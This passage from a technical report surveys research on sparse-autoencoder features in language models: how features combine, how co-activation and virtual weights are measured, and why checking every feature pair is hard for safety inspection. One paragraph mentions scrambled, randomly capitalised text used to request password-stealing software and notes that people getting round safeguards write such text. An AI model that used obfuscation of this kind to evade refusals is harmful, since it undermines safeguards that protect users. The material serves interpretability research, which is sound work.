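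Adler and colleagues found such codes in networks that they trained on Boolean formulas by ordinary gradient descent. Most of these networks had a single hidden layer. The researchers could recover the formulas from the signs of the weights alone, without running the network on any input. Matching sign patterns appeared much more often than they would by chance. As the formulas grew, accuracy broke down when the neurons had no room for more codes, and the networks did not switch to another method. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, the ICLR 2026 version of the work, presents this as a way to measure how the number of features a network can compute depends on its size. If larger models worked the same way, researchers could find which combinations a layer computes by comparing columns of weights, without checking every pair of active features. So far the evidence comes from small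 networks and artificial tasks.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on Universal AND with a learned readout and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse random connections that Hänni and colleagues use. The choice of loss also affects what a network learns. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, gave a network 50 neurons and 100 simple functions to compute, one for each input feature. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, and each feature used 5 to 7 neurons that it shared with other features. Under this loss, a network that ignored half the features scored more than 26 times higher. This is evidence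 that training can produce shared neurons, but not that it produces interactions between pairs, since each function depended on only one feature.

### Readable without being used

The random-weights theorem is awkward for interpretability because it implies that even an untrained layer, with random weights and no bias, can be used to estimate whether any two features are both on. For features A and B, the estimate is the total output of the neurons on which A and B have weights of the same sign, minus the total output of the remaining neurons. If only A is on, the two totals cancel on average. If both are on, their contributions reinforce each other in the neurons with matching signs and partly cancel in the others, so the difference is positive. With suitable scaling it equals 1 on average, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of neurons d grows.

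A researcher could therefore train a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect "A and B are both on" for any pair of features. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could probe language models for the XOR of arbitrary concepts. They also caution that the model may not use all the features that sparse autoencoders find. In the terms of the previous section, almost every pair interacts if the measured output is the activation of a neuron. Whether a pair interacts in its effect on a logit depends on whether a later part of the model uses the relevant combination of neurons.

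It takes enough dimensions, however, to read every pair correctly at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how many, for a vector that stores n features along random directions with s random features on at equal strength. For each pair, one threshold unit measures how far the vector points along the two features' directions, adds the two readings and answers yes if the total exceeds a cutoff. The dimension at which all N units start to be right on a typical input is

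d = s(3λ₁ + λ₀)², with λ₁ = √(2 ln s) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(n − s))

for the best common cutoff. This is about 2s ln n when n is vastly larger than s, and 8s ln n if the cutoff sits halfway between the ideal totals of 1 and 2. Under the stricter demand that the expected number of wrong answers approach zero, the factors 2 and 8 become 4 and 16.

The two demands differ because errors come in clusters. If one inactive feature has an unusually high reading by chance, its pair with every active feature may go wrong. In one set of simulations, none of the 4,096 random inputs produced errors, but the calculated average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per input, because very rare inputs cause enormous numbers of them. These results cover random inputs only. A safety guarantee would have to cover every possible set of active features, including the worst one, and that requires the dimension to grow in proportion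 to s² log n when s is small relative to n.

For the Llama 3.1 8B transcoders, with n = 131,072 and s = 128, Li and colleagues' finite-size version of the formula gives a requirement of about 17,000 dimensions, by this report's calculation. The model's width of 4,096 would be enough for only about 40 active features. The calculation is rough, since a trained model doesn't choose its directions at random and its features vary in strength. A model also doesn't need to get all 8.6 billion pairs right. It can work well enough if the pairs it uses are accurate and the errors on the rest have little effect on later layers.

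Passing the results on to later layers is even harder. When 128 features are on, they form 8,128 active pairs, and a layer that wrote each pair into the residual stream as a separate feature would need far more than 4,096 dimensions to keep them readable. The model can therefore keep only a small selection of the combinations its neurons make available as features for later layers.

A successful probe for a combination of two features is weak evidence that the model uses that combination. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to intervene on both features and measure their interaction in the logits.

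## The assumption that few features are active together

A dictionary of 30 million features has 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, too many to run an intervention on each, so researchers need a test that takes little compute and rules out most pairs first. The obvious test is whether two features are ever active on the same token. If they never are, the model never has to combine them, and their interaction has no practical importance. Only about 235 features are active on an average token, so one might expect few pairs to pass the test.

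However, sparsity is not enough for the argument to hold. The pairs of features that are active together must also be few across all the text the model will ever process, and a sample of text must be enough to identify them. And two features that are never active on the same token must have no joint effect that matters.

### What a billion tokens can show

At 27,495 pairs per token, a sample of T tokens can contain at most T × 27,495 different pairs. For a billion tokens, the limit is 2.7 × 10¹³, about 6 percent of all pairs. A real sample contains fewer because common pairs recur.

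This limit applies to the sample, not to the model. Suppose that features were active independently of one another and equally often, each on one token in 128,000. A given pair would then be active together an average of about 0.06 times in a billion tokens. About 94 percent of pairs would be missing from that sample, but in ten trillion tokens each pair would be active together about 600 times.

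Some real features are far more common than others. According to *Latent Terms* (2026), the features that autoencoders find in text-retrieval models roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as it is for words. Suppose the feature ranked r is active on a share 15/r of tokens, with the top 15 active on every token. The average stays close to 235 active features per token. Common features are now active together with almost every other feature at some point, while rare features are hardly ever active together. The table shows the share of all pairs that would be active together at least once if features were still independent.

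| Tokens | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 46% | 6% |
| 100 billion | 99.8% | 25% |
| 1 trillion | Nearly all | 71% |
| 10 trillion | Nearly all | 99.7% |

With unequal frequencies, pairs of features take longer to be active together, but they still eventually are. The rarest feature in this model is active on one token in two million. Real dictionaries probably contain rarer ones, which would cause further delay. But even 1 percent of the pairs is 4.5 trillion, so if the list of co-active pairs is short, it must be because features are not independent.

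### Topics and the choice of dictionary

Features do depend on one another, since a feature for Python syntax and a feature for sonnets are rarely active together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes the data as a graph of tightly connected groups of concepts with sparse links between the groups. In the extreme case, each feature belongs to one of 1,000 equally common topics and is never active outside it, so only one pair in a thousand can be active together. If all features are equally frequent, each of those pairs is active together about 61 times in a billion tokens, so a sample of that size would reveal essentially all of them.

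Even this best case for the assumption leaves 4.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, more than the 1.2 × 10¹¹ arbitrary pairs that a 100-billion-parameter model could specify. Real topics also overlap, and any feature that belongs to several topics adds pairs.

Some features exclude each other for reasons other than topic. A token in a French sentence, for example, is normally not in a German one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial benchmark designed to resemble real data, arranges its features in hierarchies in which sibling features are never active together. Such exclusions reduce the number of pairs only within each family of alternatives.

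Researchers also partly choose how sparse a dictionary is. Google DeepMind offers several dictionaries for the same place in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. For layer 12, two dictionaries of about 16,000 features have L0 values of 41 and 176. On an average token, the first has 820 active pairs and the second about 15,400, although the model's computation is the same. Training a sparser dictionary shortens the list of pairs but usually increases the reconstruction error.

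Training for sparsity can also hide co-activation. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model in which a "child" concept never occurs without its "parent", much as a word cannot be "Paris" without being a place name. The autoencoder's feature for the parent was active only when the child was absent, so a count of co-activations in that dictionary would miss that the two concepts occur together.

### Measuring how features occur together

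A raw count of the tokens on which two features are both active is not very informative by itself, because common features will often be active together by chance. Researchers therefore use measures that account for how common each feature is. Suppose feature A is active on a of N tokens, feature B on b, and both on c.

phi = (Nc − ab) / √(a(N − a) · b(N − b))

Jaccard overlap = c / (a + b − c)

PMI = log(Nc / ab)

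The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Jaccard overlap is the share of tokens with at least one of the two features that have both. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between the number of tokens with both features and the number expected by chance. Dividing PMI by log(N/c), where N is the total number of tokens and c is the number with both features, gives a normalized version, NPMI, which ranges from −1 to 1.

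For example, if A is active on 1,000 of a million tokens and B on 100, chance would bring them together 0.1 times.

| Meetings | phi | Jaccard | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| None | −0.0003 | 0 | −1 |

The first pair looks strongly related by NPMI but barely related by Jaccard overlap, which stays low whenever one feature is much rarer than the other. Phi stays close to zero when two features are never active together, so it is a poor way to detect that one excludes the other.

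Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used such measures to test whether features that occur together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the active features in the 16,000-feature dictionary with an L0 of 41. Two features counted as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A clustering algorithm then grouped the features by co-occurrence, without using their directions.

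They call the resulting groups lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. A simple classifier could predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and did so 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. Of the five measures they tried, phi matched the directions best.

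This is good evidence that topics influence which features are active together. But even if features from different lobes were never active together, three lobes of equal size would rule out only two thirds of the pairs, and the study gives no evidence of such a strict separation. Features that occur together also tend to point in similar directions, so the pairs that are active together most often are the most likely to interfere.

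*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) computed phi for all 209 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 large dictionary with 20,480 features and an L0 of 64, over 35 million tokens. About 76 percent of the values were negative, meaning that the two features were active together less often than chance would predict. The median was −0.0005, and the strongest positive pairs reached about 0.13. These figures don't show how many pairs were never active together. If two features have average frequency, a phi of −0.0005 means they were active together on about 290 tokens, instead of the 340 expected by chance. The same value means they were never active together if each is active on only one token in 2,000.

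Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for pairs of features that unexpectedly occur together. They used a dictionary of 65,536 features from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and computed NPMI for all pairs, about 2.1 billion. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active anywhere in the same document. They then kept pairs with a high NPMI whose labels had little to do with each other, which excluded pairs like "dog" and "pet".

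One test used 990 ordinary texts and 10 artificial ones that combined traits that seldom go together, such as Croatian with heavy use of emojis, or baseball rules with slang. The method recovered the planted combinations, whereas a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time. In a collection of internet comments, the method linked features for offensive language with features for race, gender and religion.

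An exhaustive search over pairs is practical for a dictionary of this size and a small set of documents. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 210,000 times as many pairs. Jiang and colleagues note that a person still has to look through the top pairs. The search finds regularities in text, which may not correspond to anything the model computes. One pair it found links biographical features with features for category labels, because Wikipedia biographies end with a list of categories.

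### Counting the pairs that never meet

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, come closest to a direct count of feature pairs that are active together. They used 24,576 features at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. To avoid accidental matches, they treated pairs that were active together 10 times or fewer as never active together.

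Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96 percent of pairs fell into that category after 2 million tokens, but only 86 percent did after 10 million. Five times as much text therefore produced at least 3.5 times as many pairs that were active together more often. That list was still growing quickly, and it held about 85 million pairs for two layers of a small model.

Balcells and colleagues judged 10 million tokens to be enough for their purposes, partly because the empty entries in their table of correlations overlapped by 97.7 percent with those from 100 million tokens. They interpret an empty entry as two features that were never active together. But a correlation is undefined only if one of the features never varies, so the empty entries may mostly reflect features that were never active at all. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the list of co-active pairs had stopped growing by 10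 million tokens.

There seems to be no comparable count for larger dictionaries. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) reports that features co-occur more often than chance predicts even in large dictionaries, though less often than in small ones.

### Whether co-activation finds the pairs that matter

Even a complete list of co-active pairs would help only if co-activation were a good guide to what the model does. Balcells and colleagues checked this by setting a feature to zero and measuring the change in the next layer's features. The correlation between two features was only weakly related to the causal effect of one on the other. They did find some clear combinations. For example, a feature for Estonia was almost never active unless earlier features for the Baltic region and for certain place names were both active.

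Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, got more encouraging results by looking at co-activation within single prompts. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the capital of China, for example, and took the five strongest features per token at each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. Removing features active on more than 1 percent of tokens left separate clusters, or modules, such as one representing China and another representing capital cities.

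They then tested the modules by intervening on them. Suppressing the China module and amplifying one for Nigeria made the model answer "Abuja" to the question about China's capital. Changing the country succeeded in 96 percent of cases, changing the relation (say, from capital to language) in 93 percent, and changing both at once in 90 percent. When they used only the most influential feature for each concept and relation, the success rates were 83, 83 and 75 percent. The additional features identified by co-activation therefore contribute to the behaviour.

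On country facts, the two interventions succeeded 96 and 93 percent of the time separately and 90 percent together. Independent success would give about 89 percent, so they barely interfered with each other. The interventions worked less well on translating words. Changing the word succeeded 75 percent of the time, changing the language 98 percent, and changing both 64 percent, compared with about 74 percent if the two were independent. For transformations of verbs, such as forming the past tense, changing both succeeded only 19 percent of the time.

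The model does combine the modules, since "Beijing" requires both China and the capital relation. But the combination follows the same pattern for ten countries and three relations, so the interaction is regular and one rule can describe it. The experiment is weaker evidence about irregular pairs. It covered a few dozen concepts and relations, and the researchers chose the relevant modules by hand from several candidates. They also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error.

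### Features that are almost always active

Like other studies that use similar filters, Deng and colleagues set aside features that are active on more than 1 percent of tokens. But when they suppressed the most frequently active features, the model's output became incoherent. These features evidently matter, and they are also active alongside the largest number of other features.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. To test whether autoencoder training creates them by accident, they removed the subspace that these features span from the last-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again.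 The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

They tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as if the dictionary used one feature for each end of a line. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others favour words that begin with a particular letter.

A dense feature is active together with nearly every other feature at some point. In the Zipf model above, about 150 features are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some 4.5 billion pairs include at least one of them, which is a tiny share of all pairs but a large share of the pairs active on any one token. Two of the types of dense feature that Sun and colleagues describe cause further problems for an inspector.

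Some dense features seem to stand for different things in different texts. One pair of opposite features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered along such directions, the output usually moved towards the idea the feature had marked in that text. A language model judging the results rated them unclear in about 4 percent of cases when it saw examples from the same text, and in 71 percent when it saw examples from other texts. If a feature's meaning depends on the text, the results of checking its pairs in one text may not hold in another.

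Other dense features regulate how confident the model is. Suppressing one of them changed the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are) far more than suppressing random features did. Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers froze the scaling factor in the model's final normalization step, which rescales the whole activation vector before the model computes logits. A feature that works through this factor changes the logit contribution of every other active feature, so in terms of the finite difference it interacts with all of them. But a single rule covers all these interactions, because the factor is the same for every feature on the token.

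### Features on different tokens

Pairs that span two tokens, like the digit features in the addition example, are far more numerous than pairs on one token. In a context of 1,000 tokens, 235 features per token give 235,000 feature activations, or 2.8 × 10¹⁰ pairs. About one in a thousand of those pairs, 2.7 × 10⁷, share a token.

The size of the corpus then no longer limits how many pairs can occur. A billion tokens divided into contexts of 1,000 could contain 2.8 × 10¹⁶ pairs, about 60 times the number in the dictionary. If features were independent and equally frequent, almost every pair would occur within some context. Longer contexts make this worse, since the number of pairs in a context grows with the square of its length.

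These pairs matter because of attention. An attention head determines how much information to move from an earlier token by multiplying a query, computed from the current token, by a key, computed from the earlier one. Features on the two tokens therefore affect the result jointly. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the token that followed the previous "Aunt". A feature for "Aunt" on the last token forms part of the query, a feature for "comes after Aunt" on the earlier token forms part of the key, and a feature for "Sally" supplies the information that the head moves. Since the head multiplies its attention by that information, the joint effect involves at least three features.

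Their own method holds attention fixed, so for this prompt it shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". In principle, they could assign a weight to every pair of query and key features, but they warn of a "quadratic explosion" in complexity. Attention patterns may also be spread across several heads.

Restricting the search to features that occur near each other still leaves many pairs. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) measured Jaccard overlap between features within sentences, paragraphs and chapters of a biology textbook, using a dictionary of about 65,000 features. A single sentence can activate thousands of features, and 2,000 features make about 2 million pairs. They found the graphs readable only after removing general-purpose features and keeping those specific to biology.

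### Features that silence each other

Filtering by co-activation also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the filter discards the pair because the inhibition works. Any score that multiplies a virtual weight by how often the two features co-activate is zero for this connection.

Ameisen and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and topics suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. To understand why the model answers a question, or why it invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The team found the connection by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This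 method requires guessing which prompts to compare.

In principle, inhibition makes two features active together less often than chance predicts, but for typical features the difference is far too small to detect. At the average frequency in the 30-million-feature dictionary, most pairs would not be active together in a billion tokens even without inhibition. It would take about 49 billion tokens before the probability of a pair never being active together by chance fell below 5 percent. With 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs to test, it would take about 550 billion tokens to reduce the expected number of chance absences to one. Even then, most of the pairs that were never active together would simply belong to different topics.

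Counts of co-active features miss cases where one feature keeps another inactive, but interventions can find them. Suppressing the feature for Michael Jordan should reactivate the "can't answer" features and change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were suppressed. This search fails when either of two features is enough to keep a third inactive, because suppressing only one has no effect on it. An inspector would then have to suppress both, and so return to testing pairs of features.

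### Text unlike the sample

A list of co-active pairs drawn from a sample is reliable only for text like that sample, and even then it is incomplete. In the Zipf model with independent features, after a billion tokens of the same kind of text, each new token would still contain about 3,500 pairs not seen before. Topic structure would reduce that number, but unfamiliar text can combine topics that rarely appeared together in the sample.

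Small changes to a text can also alter which features are active in ways that are hard to predict. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that how much an edit changes the active features does not match how much people judge it to change the text's meaning. A sample that covers a subject well may therefore miss pairs of features that appear when someone rephrases the same content.

The dictionary is also least reliable on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with many letters out of order and random capitalization. The model refused, but on the scrambled tokens nearly all the important nodes in their graph were reconstruction errors, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A list of feature pairs would not have helped, because the dictionary had hardly any features for what the model was using. People trying to get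 around a model's safeguards have good reason to write such text, and a sample of ordinary documents contains very little of it.

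## Why almost every pair of features is connected

The set of features that are active together depends on the text sampled, but virtual weights are the same on every input and can be calculated from the dictionary alone. Hardly any of them are zero in practice, so looking for zeros rules out few pairs of features. If real connections are few, as assumed, researchers need some way to tell them from the other nonzero weights.

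### Why overlap leaves so few zeros

The virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is the inner product of what s has written to the residual stream and the direction that t reads. Calculating it means multiplying the two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Attention heads can also carry the output of s to t, but the virtual weight leaves out this effect, which varies with the prompt.

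The inner product of two directions is zero only if they are at exact right angles. All the directions at right angles to the input direction of t lie in a subspace with d − 1 dimensions. The output directions of 30 million features almost certainly span the whole space, so they can't all lie in that subspace. The training loss also doesn't favor an exact zero over a very small number. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect all of their features to be connected.

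Many of these connections will arise by chance from the geometry of the space. If every direction is scaled to length 1 and chosen at random, the inner product of two directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Assuming the inner products are normally distributed, the table shows how many of the 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs in a 30-million-feature dictionary would exceed a given cutoff in absolute value by chance.

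| Cutoff in standard deviations | Overlap | Pairs above it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 1.2 trillion |
| 4 | 0.063 | 29 billion |
| 5 | 0.078 | 260 million |
| 6 | 0.094 | 890,000 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 0.125 | Fewer than one |

The largest chance overlap is thus about eight times the typical one. A cutoff of five standard deviations, which is strict for a single test, leaves each feature with about 17 accidental partners. A cutoff of eight removes nearly all of these, but it also removes every real connection weaker than 0.125, and there may be many. A feature with many inputs can activate even if each one is weak. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku take input from a variety of features for specific kinds of harm.

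Halving the noise floor takes four times the model width. Small overlaps also add up. If 235 features are active at equal strength and their directions are random, their combined effect on an unrelated feature has a standard deviation of √235/64, or about 0.24 of the input the feature would get from its own concept.

### How trained features differ from random ones

Trained features do not point in random directions. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features mostly occurred independently, so interference was noise that the network had to suppress. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead used features that occur together as words do in real text. A small autoencoder had to compress and reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

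When words tend to occur together, overlap between their directions can help. "December" and "Christmas" often share a passage, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" correctly raises the reconstruction of "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because each month occurs most often with its neighbours. Related words clustered when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The penalty favours shared directions because they need smaller weights. Giving every word its own direction of length 1 requires squared weights that sum to about 10,000, whereas projecting the words onto m shared dimensions requires a sum of m.

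Features that never occur together can also overlap more than they would by chance. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network on two groups of 100 features, with only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were large and negative. This overlap does no harm on the training data, because the two features are never active together. A large overlap can therefore mean that two features are closely related, or that nothing in training pushed them apart.

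Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that distinguishes these cases. For two features of the same dictionary, their "effective interference" is

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the overlap between the output directions, π is the share of tokens on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Two features that are never active together score zero however much they overlap. In autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia-160M, the more constrained designs reduced overlap mainly among co-active features and left the rest of the dictionary alone.

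The measure describes how features add up inside a reconstruction, and according to the paper that introduced it, neither sign implies a good or bad effect on the model's behaviour. It is also an average, so a pair active together on one token in 100 with an activation product of 1 scores the same as a pair active together on one token in 10,000 with a product of 100. A safety inspector would care far more about the second pair, so the three factors are more useful separately than as a product.

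### When overlap causes errors

Overlap between features that are active together may also cause mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, analyzes steering a model with several features at once. Each added feature slightly raises or lowers the input of every inactive feature it overlaps with. In a linear system these disturbances would average out to zero. A ReLU removes the negative ones and keeps the positive ones, so the average becomes positive. With the standard deviation of 0.24 calculated above and no threshold, inactive features would have an average activation of about 0.10. Thresholds remove most of this, but Zhou derives a limit on the number of combined features, beyond which false activations become unavoidable. The derivation assumes random directions, and the only test used features from CLEVR, a set of artificial images of simple objects.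 In that test, features with related meanings reached the limit sooner than random ones.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked whether overlap can predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong. They scored each combination by finding the concept whose direction overlaps most with the others and measuring that overlap. They first tested this on small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". Models that had seen fewer distinct commands represented the concepts with more overlap, and each model failed more often on commands with high overlap.

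They then tested Llama-3.2-3B on questions that need two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could supply each fact separately, and estimated each concept's direction from questions asking for each fact alone. Accuracy on the combined questions fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 after they grouped the questions by overlap. A second task, recalling facts in languages other than English, gave similar results for overlap between a fact and a language.

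If this held generally, an inspector could rank combinations by overlap and test only those with the most. But grouping the questions hides how much individual ones vary, so the strong correlation does not mean that overlap explains most individual errors. The study also didn't vary the overlap to see whether accuracy changed, and it used directions estimated from example prompts instead of dictionary features.

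A later paper, *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), tested whether the features that probes find for single skills predict which pairs of skills interfere in Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. None of its eight tests on held-out pairs was significant, and across 24 pairs the rank correlation was −0.16. With so few pairs, only a correlation stronger than about 0.4 would have been statistically significant, so a weak relationship remains possible. For now, overlap is a plausible way to choose which combinations to test first, but it doesn't justify skipping the others.

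### Two definitions of an interference weight

To discard accidental connections, we need a definition of "accidental". Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest two, both starting from the observed virtual weights, which they call U. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, U = WᵀW, the fixed connections from the input features to the reconstructed ones.

The first definition treats interference as the difference between a weight's observed value and its ideal value, the value it would have if the network had enough dimensions for all its features. Under the second definition, a weight is real if removing it raises the network's loss, and is interference otherwise. The two definitions can give different results for the same weight. Suppose the ideal weight is 1, the observed weight is 0.7, and removing it raises the loss. The shortfall of 0.3 is interference by the first definition, but the whole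 weight is real by the second.

In the simplest case, real weights are easy to tell from interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. The real weights, from each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

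Real and interference weights are harder to separate in language models. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) connects to both plausible and implausible next tokens, and the two groups of weights overlap in magnitude. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a network that had to imitate a sparse random set of connections among 128 features using only 16 dimensions. No size cutoff could separate its real weights from its interference weights. The noise-floor calculation above suggests the same thing, but in this network the researchers knew which connections were real.

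Both definitions are impractical for large dictionaries. The first requires storing and training a full matrix of n² weights, and the second requires testing each weight separately. Olah and colleagues therefore compared some scores that take less computation on the toy network, including the size of the weight, its average effect and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, since many real weights matter very little.

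Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, though they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. These weights are not useful to the model, so they should not implement anything it learned to do. But they still affect the computation, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Ignoring them is therefore safer when the concern is a learned plan than when it is an attacker searching for unusual inputs.

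### Weighting connections by use

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by combining each virtual weight with data on when the two features are active. Write V for the virtual weight, aₛ for the activation of the source feature and aₜ for that of the target. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

where E is the average over all tokens and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. It is the average amount that the source contributes directly to the target while the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

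TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here, tokens count for more when the target is strongly active on them. Ameisen and colleagues made this change because weak activations often have mixed meanings. Dividing by E[aₜ] also keeps a target from scoring low merely because it is rarely active.

In an 18-layer model, one feature prompts the model to name a game. Its largest virtual weights mostly connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

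They also measured how many virtual weights go unused. For 1,000 features that matter in addition problems, they took every connection to and from other features and recorded whether the pair was ever active together in about 150 million tokens. The smallest weights were used least, often with only a few percent of pairs ever active together. Even among the positive weights in the top ten-thousandth of a percent, a significant proportion were never used. They treat this as only suggestive of interference, because a larger sample might include tokens where the connections matter. The caution is justified, because most pairs of rare features would look unused in a sample of that size even if their connections mattered.

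TWERA moves some extremely small virtual weights to the top of the list. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 10 on half of the tokens where the target is active, and the virtual weight is 0.01. Its TWERA is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. A more specific source, with an activation of 10 on 1% of those tokens and a weight of 0.3, gets 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The common feature ranks higher although its weight is one-thirtieth as large. The score also misses inhibition, for the reason given in the previous section, and it covers only the direct path, without attention. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation, so TWERA no longer describes the weights alone. This removes much of the advantage that virtual weights had over lists of co-active features.

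### Scoring every connection in a small model

Neither score measures whether a connection affects the model's final prediction. To measure that, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic trained a language model small enough that they could score every connection, and reported the results in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has one layer, a width of 256, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It omits the normalization steps that would otherwise make the paths through the model depend on the prompt. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP, then wrote the whole model as a set of fixed connections between tokens, positions, features and logits.

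The original model has 2.9 million parameters. The expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights, in six families.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to a logit | 21 million |
| Current token or position to a feature | 21 million |
| Feature to a logit | 17 million |
| Token or position that an attention head moves, to a logit | 84 million |
| Token or position that an attention head moves, to a feature | 84 million |
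| Pair of tokens or positions, to how strongly a head attends from one to the other | 105 million |

With an error term for what the transcoder misses, the expanded version reproduces the original's output exactly. Since there is only one layer, no feature feeds into another. The results therefore describe how features connect to the model's inputs and outputs, and only suggest how features might connect to each other in a deeper model.

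Turner, Wu and Batson score each weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. They estimate how far the next-token probabilities would shift if someone removed the weight. For a weight w from a source to the logit of token j, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. If token j is never plausible when the source is active, pⱼ is close to zero and even a large weight has almost no effect.

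A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a connection to a logit, the change in loss on one token is

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if token j is the correct one

and only the first term if it is not. Suppose sw = 2 and pⱼ = 0.001. When j is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0009. When j is right, removing it raises the loss by about 2. The weight is helpful overall if j is correct more than about once in 2,300 such cases. Because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, it takes a great deal of text to find out which effect is larger.

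The connection from "IN" to "utions", mentioned earlier, shows what the scores add. Turner, Wu and Batson found it while studying how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The direct path from the current token, the attention path and the MLP path each favour a different wrong token, and "E" wins because it ranks fairly high on all three. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN", because the other paths outweigh it. It is also harmful, since any effect it has favours a wrong token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves "E" to second place, behind "T", and leaves a list of plausible capital-letter endings.

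For other features, the raw weights are already informative. One feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of French words, however, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but some of the most harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

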